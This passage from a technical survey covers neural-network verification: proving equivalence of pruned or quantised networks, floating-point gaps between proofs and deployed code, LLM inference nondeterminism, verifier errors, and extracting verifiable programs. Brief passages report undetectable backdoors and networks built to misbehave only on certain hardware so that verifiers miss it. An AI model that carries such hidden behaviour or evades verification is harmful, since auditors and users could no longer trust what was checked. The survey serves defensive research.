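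Kaulen's normal network may soon provide a direct test of Zhang and Sun's 67.49 per cent limit on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. The network has 658 unsettled images at 2/255, and proofs for 146 of them would raise its certified accuracy above that limit.

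## Can two networks be shown to compute the same function?

A proof about a network covers one set of weights, and engineers often change the weights before they deploy the network. They may prune it by removing ReLUs or weights that seem to contribute little, quantise it, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, or retrain it on new examples. They may also run it on encrypted data, using schemes that let a server add and multiply numbers it cannot read. Addition and multiplication alone cannot compute a ReLU exactly, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial.

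After such a change, an engineer could prove every property again for the new network. Proving instead that the new network matches the old one can also cover good behaviour that nobody has written down as a property. An approximate match weakens the properties slightly. If the old network's output never exceeds 1 and the new network's output is always within 0.05 of the old one's, the new output never exceeds 1.05.

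### Degrees of equivalence

Let f be the old network and g the new one, with scores f_i(x) and g_i(x) for label i. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define several forms of equivalence over a set of inputs X. The main ones are:

- Strict equivalence, or exact parity: f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.
- Equivalence within a tolerance δ: |f_i(x) − g_i(x)| ≤ δ for every label i and every x in X. (Most papers write ε for the tolerance, and some require the difference to be strictly smaller.)
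- Top-label equivalence: the label with the highest f_i(x) is also the label with the highest g_i(x), for every x in X.
- Top-k equivalence: the k highest-scoring labels are the same and in the same order, for every x in X.

Two networks can produce nearly equal scores and still choose different labels, as with (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), which differ by only 0.01. A larger difference can leave the order of the labels unchanged. In an example from Eleftheriadis and colleagues, the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) differ by up to 0.1 but rank all three labels the same way. Top-label equivalence therefore suits a classifier, while a tolerance suits a network whose output is a quantity, such as a dose.

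Tolerances also add up. If an engineer prunes a network and then quantises it, and each step changes the output by at most 0.05, the final network may differ from the original by up to 0.1. If each step instead preserves strict equivalence, so does the whole sequence, and the same is true of top-label equivalence.

A few kinds of rewriting preserve strict equivalence. An engineer can swap two ReLUs together with their weights, delete a ReLU that is always off, or double the weights going into a ReLU and halve those coming out. Compression and retraining almost never preserve equivalence. For example, rounding a weight from 0.998 to 1 changes a ReLU's output for almost every input that turns it on, so the network stays equivalent only if later layers cancel the change exactly.

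Replacing ReLUs with polynomials has the same effect. Network A computes |z|, where z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. A version for encrypted data could return z² + 0.125 instead, which is within 0.125 of |z| over this range but equals it at only four values of z. The tolerance may not hold outside the range. At z = 10, the polynomial returns 100.125 instead of 10.

### One function, two networks

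Strict equivalence can hold between networks with quite different weights. Network B takes the same inputs as network A and computes

B(x1, x2) = 2ReLU(z) − z.

Network B returns 2z − z = z if z is at least 0, and 0 − z = −z if z is negative. It therefore also computes |z|, although it has only one ReLU. To prove from the weights that the two networks compute the same function, a verifier has to bound the difference D = A − B.

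Interval arithmetic on each network separately gives a very loose result:

- A lies in [0, 2].
- 2ReLU(z) lies in [0, 2] and −z lies in [−1, 1], so B lies in [−1, 3].
- D lies in [0 − 3, 2 − (−1)] = [−3, 3].

Linear bounds do better, especially if the verifier first writes the difference as one formula:

D = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) − 2ReLU(z) + z = ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) + z.

For the upper limit, ReLU(−z) gets its upper line, (1 − z)/2, and ReLU(z) gets a lower line, z/2:

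D ≤ (1 − z)/2 − z/2 + z = 1/2.

For the lower limit, ReLU(−z) gets the lower line −z/2 and ReLU(z) gets the upper line (z + 1)/2:

D ≥ −z/2 − (z + 1)/2 + z = −1/2.

The difference therefore lies in [−1/2, 1/2]. Linear bounds on each network separately would put both outputs in [0, 1] and the difference in [−1, 1], so working with a single formula halves the range. But a possible difference of 1/2 is still large for outputs between 0 and 1. Other lines can't reduce it, because at z = 0, bounds that treat the ReLUs separately allow one to return 1/2 while the other returns 0.

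Splitting on the sign of z removes the remaining error:

- If z ≥ 0, then D = 0 − z + z = 0.
- If z < 0, then D = −z − 0 + z = 0.

The difference is exactly 0 on the whole domain, which proves strict equivalence.

An engineer can try to compare two networks with any verifier by giving both the same input and adding a layer that subtracts their outputs. Eleftheriadis and colleagues instead use a logic solver to search for an input that violates the chosen form of equivalence. They report that this method does not scale to networks of the size normally used to recognize handwritten digits.

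*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) automatically splits a set of inputs into pieces on which both networks are linear. The method sends the set through the first network and splits it whenever a ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others. It then sends each piece through the second network and splits it again in the same way. A linear program can then find the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on each final piece.

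This works for networks with different structures, but it is a poor choice for near-copies. If the two networks differ only by rounding, matching ReLUs switch on at almost the same inputs, and splitting on both creates extremely thin pieces. These pieces add computation and can cause numerical errors in the linear solver.

### Following the difference through the layers

Bounding the outputs of two near-copies separately ignores their similarity, so the bound on their difference can be loose even when a network is compared with itself. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) bound the output of a network with two ReLUs between 0 and 3. Subtracting two such ranges only shows that the network and its copy differ by at most 3.

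Differential verification avoids this by bounding the difference between the networks at every layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced the idea with a tool called ReluDiff in 2020. Suppose a layer has weights W and biases b in f, and W′ and b′ in g. The difference after the weighted sums is

W × (difference so far) + (W − W′) × (values in g) + (b − b′).

The difference between the two networks' activations starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. If all the weights and biases match, the difference stays at 0 through every layer. If they nearly match, it stays small as long as the layers don't amplify it much.

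Take f(x) = 1.98 × ReLU(0.99x) and a rounded copy g(x) = 2 × ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1:

1. Before the first layer, the difference is 0.
2. After the first weights, it is (0.99 − 1)x, which lies in [−0.01, 0.01].
3. The difference between two ReLU outputs always lies between 0 and the difference between their inputs, so it stays in [−0.01, 0.01].
4. After the second weights, it is 1.98 times a number in [−0.01, 0.01], plus (1.98 − 2) × ReLU(x). It therefore lies in [−0.0398, 0.0198].

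This proves that the networks are equivalent within a tolerance of 0.04. The tolerance can't be below 0.0398, because the networks differ by that much at x = 1. Bounding each network separately shows only that f lies between 0 and 1.9602 and g between 0 and 2, which would allow a difference of up to 2.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that does this with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and shared unknowns. VeryDiff calculates one zonotope for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference between them. All three share the unknowns that describe the input, so VeryDiff can relate the outputs of f and g for the same x.

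In each pair of matching ReLUs, each ReLU can be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine combinations. For six of them, VeryDiff has a linear formula that adds no new error to the difference. It approximates the other three, including the case where both ReLUs are undecided. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the range of one input in half and tries again on each half.

The method depends on pairing the right ReLUs. Swapping network A's two ReLUs doesn't change its output, so the true difference between A and the swapped copy is 0. But when a verifier compares them, it pairs a ReLU that receives z with one that receives −z. Their inputs differ by 2z, which can be anything from −2 to 2, and their outputs can differ by up to 1 in either direction. With two such pairs, the bound on the total difference is [−2, 2], which is wider than the [−1, 1] from separate linear bounds.

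Nothing makes similar features end up in the same positions in two networks trained separately, so tracking the differences between the networks helps little, even if they have the same shape. VeryDiff also requires both networks to have the same number of layers. Corresponding layers can differ in width, because the tool can fill the gaps left by pruned ReLUs with zeros.

### Success rates after pruning

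Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other verifiers, including alpha,beta-CROWN, on pruned networks. The figures below are for equivalence within a tolerance, with a time limit of two minutes per problem.

| | ACAS Xu networks | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 45 networks with 5 inputs each | 784 inputs, two layers of 100 ReLUs |
| Pruning | 5 to 30% of ReLUs removed | 5% of ReLUs removed |
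| Tolerance | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Problems | 306 | 701 |
| VeryDiff | 150 proofs, 153 counterexamples | 352 proofs, 62 counterexamples |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 121 proofs, 150 counterexamples | 175 proofs, 110 counterexamples |
| Marabou | 110 proofs, 109 counterexamples | 10 proofs, 24 counterexamples |
| Path enumeration (2021) | 37 proofs, 142 counterexamples | 0 proofs, 103 counterexamples |

VeryDiff settled almost all the ACAS Xu problems, and in half of them the pruned network was not equivalent to the original. The experiment had already excluded problems where the networks clearly disagreed at the centre of the input region. Removing even a modest share of an ACAS Xu network's ReLUs therefore often changes its scores by more than 0.05 on at least one input.

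For the digit classifier, 41 per cent of the problems remained unsolved. Their input regions let every pixel change by 3 to 6 brightness steps or let 15 to 24 chosen pixels take any value. The comparison probably understates alpha,beta-CROWN's performance, because every tool ran on a single processor core and alpha,beta-CROWN works best on a graphics processor. It still found more counterexamples than VeryDiff for the digit classifier, probably because it searches for them with adversarial attacks.

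Tracking the difference between the two networks helped far more on the digit problems than on the ACAS Xu aircraft problems. Without it, VeryDiff proved 23 of the digit problems instead of 352, but 149 of the ACAS Xu problems instead of 150. Splitting the input ranges can make up for looser bounds with the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but rarely with the 784 inputs of a digit network.

Retraining makes proofs harder because it moves the weights further apart. Teuber and colleagues also removed 21 or 51 per cent of the weights from digit classifiers and retrained them. VeryDiff then proved equivalence within 1.0 for 484 of 3,200 problems, or 15 per cent. On small networks that identify rice varieties, tracking the difference often made proofs over 100 times faster when the total change in the weights was below 20. The speedup shrank as the weights moved further apart and when the networks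 had four hidden layers instead of two.

The digit classifier with two layers of 100 ReLUs was 96.54 per cent accurate both before and after pruning removed 21 per cent of its weights. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equivalence, because the two versions may make their mistakes on different images. Each misclassifies 346 of 10,000 test images, so they could disagree on as many as 692.

Teuber and colleagues left quantised networks out of their comparison. They point out that the available equivalence tools have no principled way to account for floating-point rounding, which can matter for quantisation because it is itself a form of rounding. Other researchers have built verifiers specifically for quantised networks, such as QEBVerif.

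### Agreement on the label

A classifier's users mostly care about its label, but tracking differences between two networks doesn't help prove top-label equivalence. On one set of 1,199 digit problems, VeryDiff proved 885 with difference tracking on and 895 with it off, because the extra calculation took time without tightening the result.

This happens because a small difference can always change which label wins a tie. If each score changes by at most 1 between f and g, the winning label's lead over another label can shrink by up to 2. If the only known bound is that the lead in f is at least 0, the lead in g could be −2, so the label might change.

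A guarantee becomes possible if it covers only inputs on which f has a clear winner. Classifiers usually convert scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^(score) for each label by the sum over all labels. If f gives a label a confidence of at least c, its lead over every other label is at least

ln(c/(1 − c)).

For a confidence of 90 per cent, this is ln 9, or about 2.2. A reduction of 2 still leaves the label ahead, so g must choose it too. With a tolerance of 1, the guarantee holds for every input on which f is at least 88.1 per cent confident.

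Teuber and colleagues turn this into the property that g must give the same label as f whenever f's confidence is at least c. They tested it on networks that classify jets of particles from the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors need very small, fast networks. The networks have 16 inputs, two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 ReLUs, and five labels. The researchers removed 10 to 50 per cent of the ReLUs, retrained the networks briefly, and checked the property for values of c from 0.5 to 0.9999999 over wide ranges of all the inputs.

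VeryDiff proved 77 of the 1,600 problems and found counterexamples to 1,427. Alpha,beta-CROWN proved 18. Many of the counterexamples are unsurprising because pruning had badly damaged some of the networks, including one whose accuracy fell from 75 to 37 per cent.

In one of the best results, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove agreement at a threshold of 0.9 for a network with two layers of 20 ReLUs, after 10 per cent of the ReLUs had been removed. This guarantee covers a whole region of measurements, whereas most local robustness proofs cover small changes to one input. Proofs at a threshold of 0.9999999 are much weaker because they apply only when f is almost certain. If f never reaches the threshold, the property holds trivially.

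### Certificates for most inputs

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, argue that one rare disagreement should not disqualify a useful compressed network. Their method certifies that f and g agree within a tolerance δ on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region:

P(|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ) ≥ γ, for x drawn at random from the region.

SimCert tracks the difference between the two networks through their layers and bounds it above and below with two linear formulas in the input x. It calculates the mean and variance of each formula and uses Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, to limit how often the formula can go beyond the tolerance. The certificate has no statistical error because the method uses no sampling, but it assumes that the inputs vary independently.

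The limits can be very loose. In an example from the paper, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. SimCert certifies agreement on at least 23.6 per cent of inputs, compared with 13.9 per cent for an older method that ignores the variance. But the same two formulas guarantee agreement on 78 per cent of inputs, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56. This direct calculation is easy with one input variable but much harder with many, where a general inequality is more useful.

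Li and colleagues tested SimCert on a network that classifies small colour photographs and has five layers of 2,048 ReLUs and about 23 million weights. They let 30 random pixels vary and calculated how much each pixel's value could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the certificate failed. They used NeuroDiff, a successor to ReluDiff, to calculate the limits for agreement on all inputs.

| Share of network pruned | Tolerance | Distance for all inputs | Distance for 99.99% of inputs |
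|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Allowing the guarantee to fail for one input in 10,000 increases the distance by only 9 to 20 per cent, so the guarantee for all inputs seems preferable in this experiment. The tolerance rises with the amount of pruning, so the distances don't show that pruning 15 per cent is safer than pruning 10 per cent.

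A certificate for 99.99 per cent of inputs also doesn't limit how badly the networks disagree on the rest. This may be acceptable when inputs vary by chance, as with sensor noise, but the certificate gives no protection against someone who searches for the exceptions. Real photographs also don't vary by independent changes to 30 pixels.

### Hardness and the limits of testing

Proving that two networks are equivalent is at least as hard as proving a simple property of one. For example, if network g always returns 0, proving that network f is equivalent to g within 0.05 means proving that f's output always lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

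In 2021, Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least a given amount is NP-complete. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, which matches the result for properties of a single network. The 2024 paper extends both results to top-label equivalence. These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out fast proofs for a network and its lightly pruned copy.

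Testing is easier for equivalence than for correctness. The old network supplies the expected outputs, so engineers don't need people to label examples and can run as many random inputs as they have time for. But random tests can miss a small region where the networks disagree, such as a corner of the domain where one extra ReLU switches on. Engineers who can read the weights may notice that ReLU and test there.

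*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two networks can differ even though no efficient test of their inputs and outputs reveals the difference. A customer who can only query a network therefore cannot, in general, confirm that it is equivalent to the one an auditor approved.

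## Does a proof about the model hold for the system that runs?

Network A's output has been proved to equal |x1 − x2| exactly. But for the inputs (0.7, 0.2), a computer using 64-bit arithmetic returns 0.49999999999999994 instead of 0.5. Binary digits can't represent 0.7 or 0.2 exactly, so the computer stores the nearest numbers it can, and their difference is slightly below 0.5. The proof is correct, but it assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, which the computer only approximates.

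Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for this difference between the network as a function on real numbers and the code that runs on hardware. They want researchers either to verify the actual program or to show that guarantees about the idealised network also hold for it. An error of 6 × 10^(−17) would hardly ever matter, but rounding errors can be much larger, and their size depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

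### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a limited number of significant digits and a scale, much like a number in scientific notation. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. Just above 2^53, which is about 9 quadrillion, it can represent only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 doesn't fit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in which the computer rounds every result down:

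- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds down to 2^53.
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1, because the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1.

A neuron computes a sum like this over all its inputs. There are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. The one a computer uses depends on its processor, its software libraries and how many inputs it handles at once. On some systems the order can change from run to run.

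Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic too, and careful ones allow for their own rounding by moving lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting range is certain to contain the exact real-number result, which Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the range to contain every result that the deployed network could return. The sum above shows how a verifier can have the first without the second:

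- If the verifier follows the order 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the first step gives a range from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and the final range is [0, 2].
- If it follows the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, no rounding occurs and the final range is [1, 1].

Both ranges contain the exact answer, 1. But a device that adds in the first order returns 0, which lies outside [1, 1]. A verifier that used the second order would therefore report that the output is always at least 1, which is false for that device.

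Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the device. They also prove that a verifier's range can miss a possible output if the device may add in any order. Zonotopes and CROWN have the same problem, because they offer no extra protection for a plain sum of constants. Sorting the numbers doesn't solve it, since neither decreasing order nor decreasing absolute value always produces the smallest possible result. They suspect but have not proved that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

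In tests of well-known verifiers on networks altered to misbehave only in certain computing environments, every verifier missed the misbehaviour in at least some cases.

Those networks were built to deceive, so they say little about how often rounding invalidates an honest proof. That depends on the margin. By a standard result, the error from adding n numbers in any order is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

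where u is about 6 × 10^(−8) for 32-bit numbers. For 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.005. A proof that one label leads by 0.5 would survive an error of that size, but a proof that it leads by 0.001 might not. Branch and bound closes a case as soon as the margin is positive, however small, so a finished proof may leave almost no room for rounding. An engineer can ask for more room by proving a stricter property, such as an output of at most 0.59 when the real limit is 0.6.

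A verifier could also widen every neuron's range by the error limit, which would cover all orders of addition. The extra width would then grow through the layers, as it does with any loose bound. This method would not cover libraries that replace the sums with a different calculation, as some do for convolutions.

### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is switched off. The answers should be identical, because the software then always takes the token with the highest score.

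Horace He published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same model on the same prompt, without random sampling, produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

The same prompt can produce different answers mainly because the server processes requests in batches, whose size varies with the number of users at the time. A different batch size changes the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is chosen. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can be quite different.

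In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the study reports that a language model's usual calculations seldom depend on which parallel processor finishes its part of a sum first. Many engineers had blamed this unpredictable order for inconsistent outputs. Varying batch sizes affect services that run on ordinary processors as well as those that use graphics processors.

The study's remedy was to rewrite the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All the runs then gave the same answer, but they took longer. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch to use the slower code. The server's speed fell by 56 per cent, to about 415 tokens per second.

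Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. It may also calculate a token's scores either while generating text or while rereading existing text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these choices change the scores in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Both programs now have a mode meant to give repeatable results.

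For the model Llama 3.1 8B, both special modes produced identical scores in all 784 comparisons when they used FlashAttention 3, a standard program for the attention step. When SGLang used a different attention program, only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating and rereading matched. Results for another model, Gemma 3 4B, were much worse. The table shows how many comparisons matched. Its first four rows are for FlashAttention 3.

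| Software and mode | Different batches | Prompt split into pieces | Generating or rereading | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
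| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The test is strict because a single different bit anywhere in the list of scores counts as a mismatch. Most such differences would not change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Still, an engineer who switches on a "deterministic" mode can't assume it works for every model.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a system with a proof of repeatability. Vosti fixes the method for each calculation in advance, whatever the load. One part of the proof shows by induction that every stored result equals a freshly calculated one, so sharing or deleting stored results cannot change the scores. The other part shows that the programs on the graphics processor perform the same operations in the same order for each request. The proof assumes that the compiler translates these programs correctly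 and that the two parts of the proof fit together as intended.

Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's default mode. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster standard code and controls the size of the batches it receives. It reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant methods, so the slowdown from making results repeatable may keep shrinking.

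A repeatable system can still return the wrong scores, as Qin and colleagues say of their definition. But repeatability makes a practical proof easier, because if the device always adds numbers in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order.

### Changing the arithmetic or verifying the code

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as a thousandth. Then 0.7 − 0.2 becomes 700 − 200 = 500, which is exact, and sums come out the same in any order as long as the numbers stay within the permitted range. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification. However, converting a network to fixed point changes its weights, so an earlier proof no longer covers it.

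The other option is to keep floating-point arithmetic and verify the program that uses it. The standard file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't contain enough detail for this. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution in one sentence, with no mathematical definition. Researchers therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and give it to a software verifier, a tool that analyses code using the computer's actual arithmetic.

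*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of what such a tool should catch. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), is sometimes used in place of the sigmoid, and it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does:

- For x = 15, the result is 15/16 = 0.9375.
- For x = 15.00000286, the computer rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, and the result is 0.93749994.

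A monotonicity proof about the real function is therefore false for this code.

The same paper tested eight software verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. One obstacle is that different C libraries compute functions such as the exponential slightly differently, but supplying the tools with explicit code for these functions made little difference.

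One advantage of floating-point numbers for proof is that there are finitely many of them. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the researchers could establish the right verdicts for functions with one input by trying every value. Two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations.

### Who checks the verifier?

About one in five of the verdicts from these software verifiers was wrong. The specialised tools for neural networks have a better record, but they contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample:

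| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's figure is weak evidence about the field because the tool is an early prototype, and its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made it write out invalid counterexamples. He has since fixed the bug. The figures for NeuralSAT and nnenum are more worrying because both are established tools, although the published counts don't separate false proofs from missing counterexamples.

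The counts may also be too low, because a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Some developers look for such errors in other ways. The SAT ReLU benchmark is built from logic formulas with known answers, so a false proof shows up immediately. ACT runs its networks on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the limits it has calculated.

Rounding complicates even the task of checking a counterexample. Suppose a property says that x + 1 is at most 1.1 for every x up to 0.1. The property is true, but the input 0.10005, just outside that range, gives 1.10005. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the stated limits, so the organisers could in principle have accepted this input as a counterexample while also accepting another tool's proof that the property holds.

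The 2026 rules require the input to obey its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check whether the output violates the property. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference software also rounds numbers. Borderline cases can therefore have a different answer on another machine.

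### Proofs that a smaller program can check

A verifier is a large program that searches for a proof, often on a graphics processor. If it also writes the proof down, a much smaller program can check the proof, and an engineer then has to trust only the checker.

The tent network shows why checking a proof is easier than finding one. To prove that the network's output never exceeds 0.6, a verifier must find that splitting on the sign of z is enough and that a slope of 0.5 works when z is at least 0. The checker receives both facts. It calculates the upper bounds of 0 and 0.5 for the two cases, confirms that the cases cover every input, and accepts the proof. A mistake in the search can produce a false result only if the checker is also wrong.

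This would remove one assumption from the vancomycin proof, in which Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it. But a long proof takes a long time to check, and if the checker uses real numbers, the implementation gap remains.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a single system meant to deal with both problems. It is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. An engineer defines a network once, and TorchLean uses that definition to train it, run it and prove properties of it. Engineers usually export a network to another format before verifying it, and a mistake in the export can leave the verifier checking a different function.

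The same definition can use several kinds of number. Real numbers or intervals allow ordinary proofs, while a model of 32-bit arithmetic that specifies every bit also describes the rounding. George and colleagues prove that the basic operations in this model give the exact result, correctly rounded, if no number overflows.

TorchLean can also check certificates from other verifiers. Each certificate contains the limits for each neuron and the slopes used to calculate them, and Lean repeats the calculation. For a simple handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs, Lean confirmed robustness to changes of up to 0.02 on 318 of 360 test images, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

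TorchLean is still limited on larger problems. On 30 robustness problems for a fully connected digit network, its own version of CROWN with adjustable slopes proved 6. An external alpha-CROWN program reported 13, but its results count as checked only after Lean has repeated them. For speed, these checks used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose behavior Lean's proof checker can't verify. The detailed model of 32-bit arithmetic is far too slow for routine use. One stage of training a controller took 1,212 seconds with it, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python.

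Code for graphics processors also remains outside the proof. TorchLean states what each operation should compute and explicitly assumes that the processor does so, which engineers can test. George and colleagues also show that the system catches ordinary programming errors, such as adding a list of biases along the wrong dimension of a table or letting a language model see the tokens it should be predicting. Such errors can change a network's function far more than rounding does, and a verifier given the wrong network may still return a valid proof about it.

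### Aviation

In aviation, a proof about the trained model is only part of the case for approval. In a benchmark description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, Collins Aerospace says that certification authorities will approve safety-critical aircraft functions only if they are designed and verified with high-assurance methods. It calls assessing a trained model's correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that the model has no unintended functions. That step isn't enough, because an assessment of the model as a function on real numbers would miss unintended behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments, as it does in the networks that Szász and colleagues altered.

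The gap between the proven model and the running system is also easier to close in aircraft than in many other settings. A manufacturer can fix the processor, the compiler and the order of every addition before seeking approval, and networks like those in ACAS Xu are small. The verifier can then model the arithmetic that the aircraft will use.

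## Can the proof be moved from the network to a program or to its outputs?

Engineers who can't prove a property of a network can sometimes replace it with a simpler program that does the same job and is much easier to verify. Understanding how the network works inside may also lead to a shorter proof. Alternatively, a small trusted program can check each output as it appears, which removes the need to prove anything about the network.

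### Replacing a network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions, with an action at the end of each path. Each question compares one input with a threshold, such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?" Each path therefore covers a box of inputs that all lead to the same action, and logic solvers handle such boxes easily.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extract trees from networks that have learned to control something. Copying the network's recorded actions isn't enough, because a slightly wrong tree soon reaches states that the network never visited. Their method, VIPER, starts with the network's own play and then repeats these steps:

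1. Let the current tree play, and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up the network's action in each of those states and add it to the collection of examples.
3. Train a new tree on the collection, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost a lot.

In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is moving away but can lose the point just before it arrives. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong had 769 nodes and matched the network's perfect score in tests. An older method that didn't weight states by how much a wrong move matters needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Finding how far a state could change without changing the tree's action took under 3 seconds. For a network with the same inputs, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. Verifiers have become much faster since.

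Bastani and colleagues proved more about a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the equations of motion are known. A tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests. They then used Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a way the tree could lose, and it found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network didn't have this fault, although it may have had others that nobody found. They fixed the tree by adding one question at the top. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

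This proof covers the tree, not the network. The two had equal scores, but they almost certainly don't have input-output parity. Suppose a network moves right whenever x1 is greater than x2. The boundary between its actions is a diagonal line. A tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate that line with steps. However many steps the tree has, it will disagree with the network on some inputs near the line. Engineers who want the guarantee therefore have to deploy the tree.

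A tree can also inherit a network's faults. In another test, the network and its tree both got perfect scores for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Neither was stable, because the score required only that the pole didn't fall too far. To get a provably stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a classical control method instead of the network.

*MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance. They can become very large, and a tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the calculations of such deep trees, though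 a solver may still be able to check them. The Pong tree received positions and speeds instead of pixels, so its guarantee doesn't cover the software that finds the ball in the image.

### Turning a small network into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract ordinary code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in a list of numbers called the hidden state. For adding two binary numbers, it works as follows:

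1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that passes every test.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, then round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Run the network on many examples and group its hidden states into clusters. Binary addition produces four clusters, which represent two bits: the digit to write down and the carry.
4. Make a table of how each input changes these bits, and search for the shortest formulas that fit the table.

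The rounding can make the program more accurate than the network. In the earlier example of an imperfectly learned absolute difference, it would turn the weights 0.998 and −1.003 into 1 and −1.

For a column with digits c and d and an incoming carry b, MIPS found these rules:

- Write 1 if b + c + d is odd, and 0 otherwise.
- Carry 1 if b + c + d is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise.

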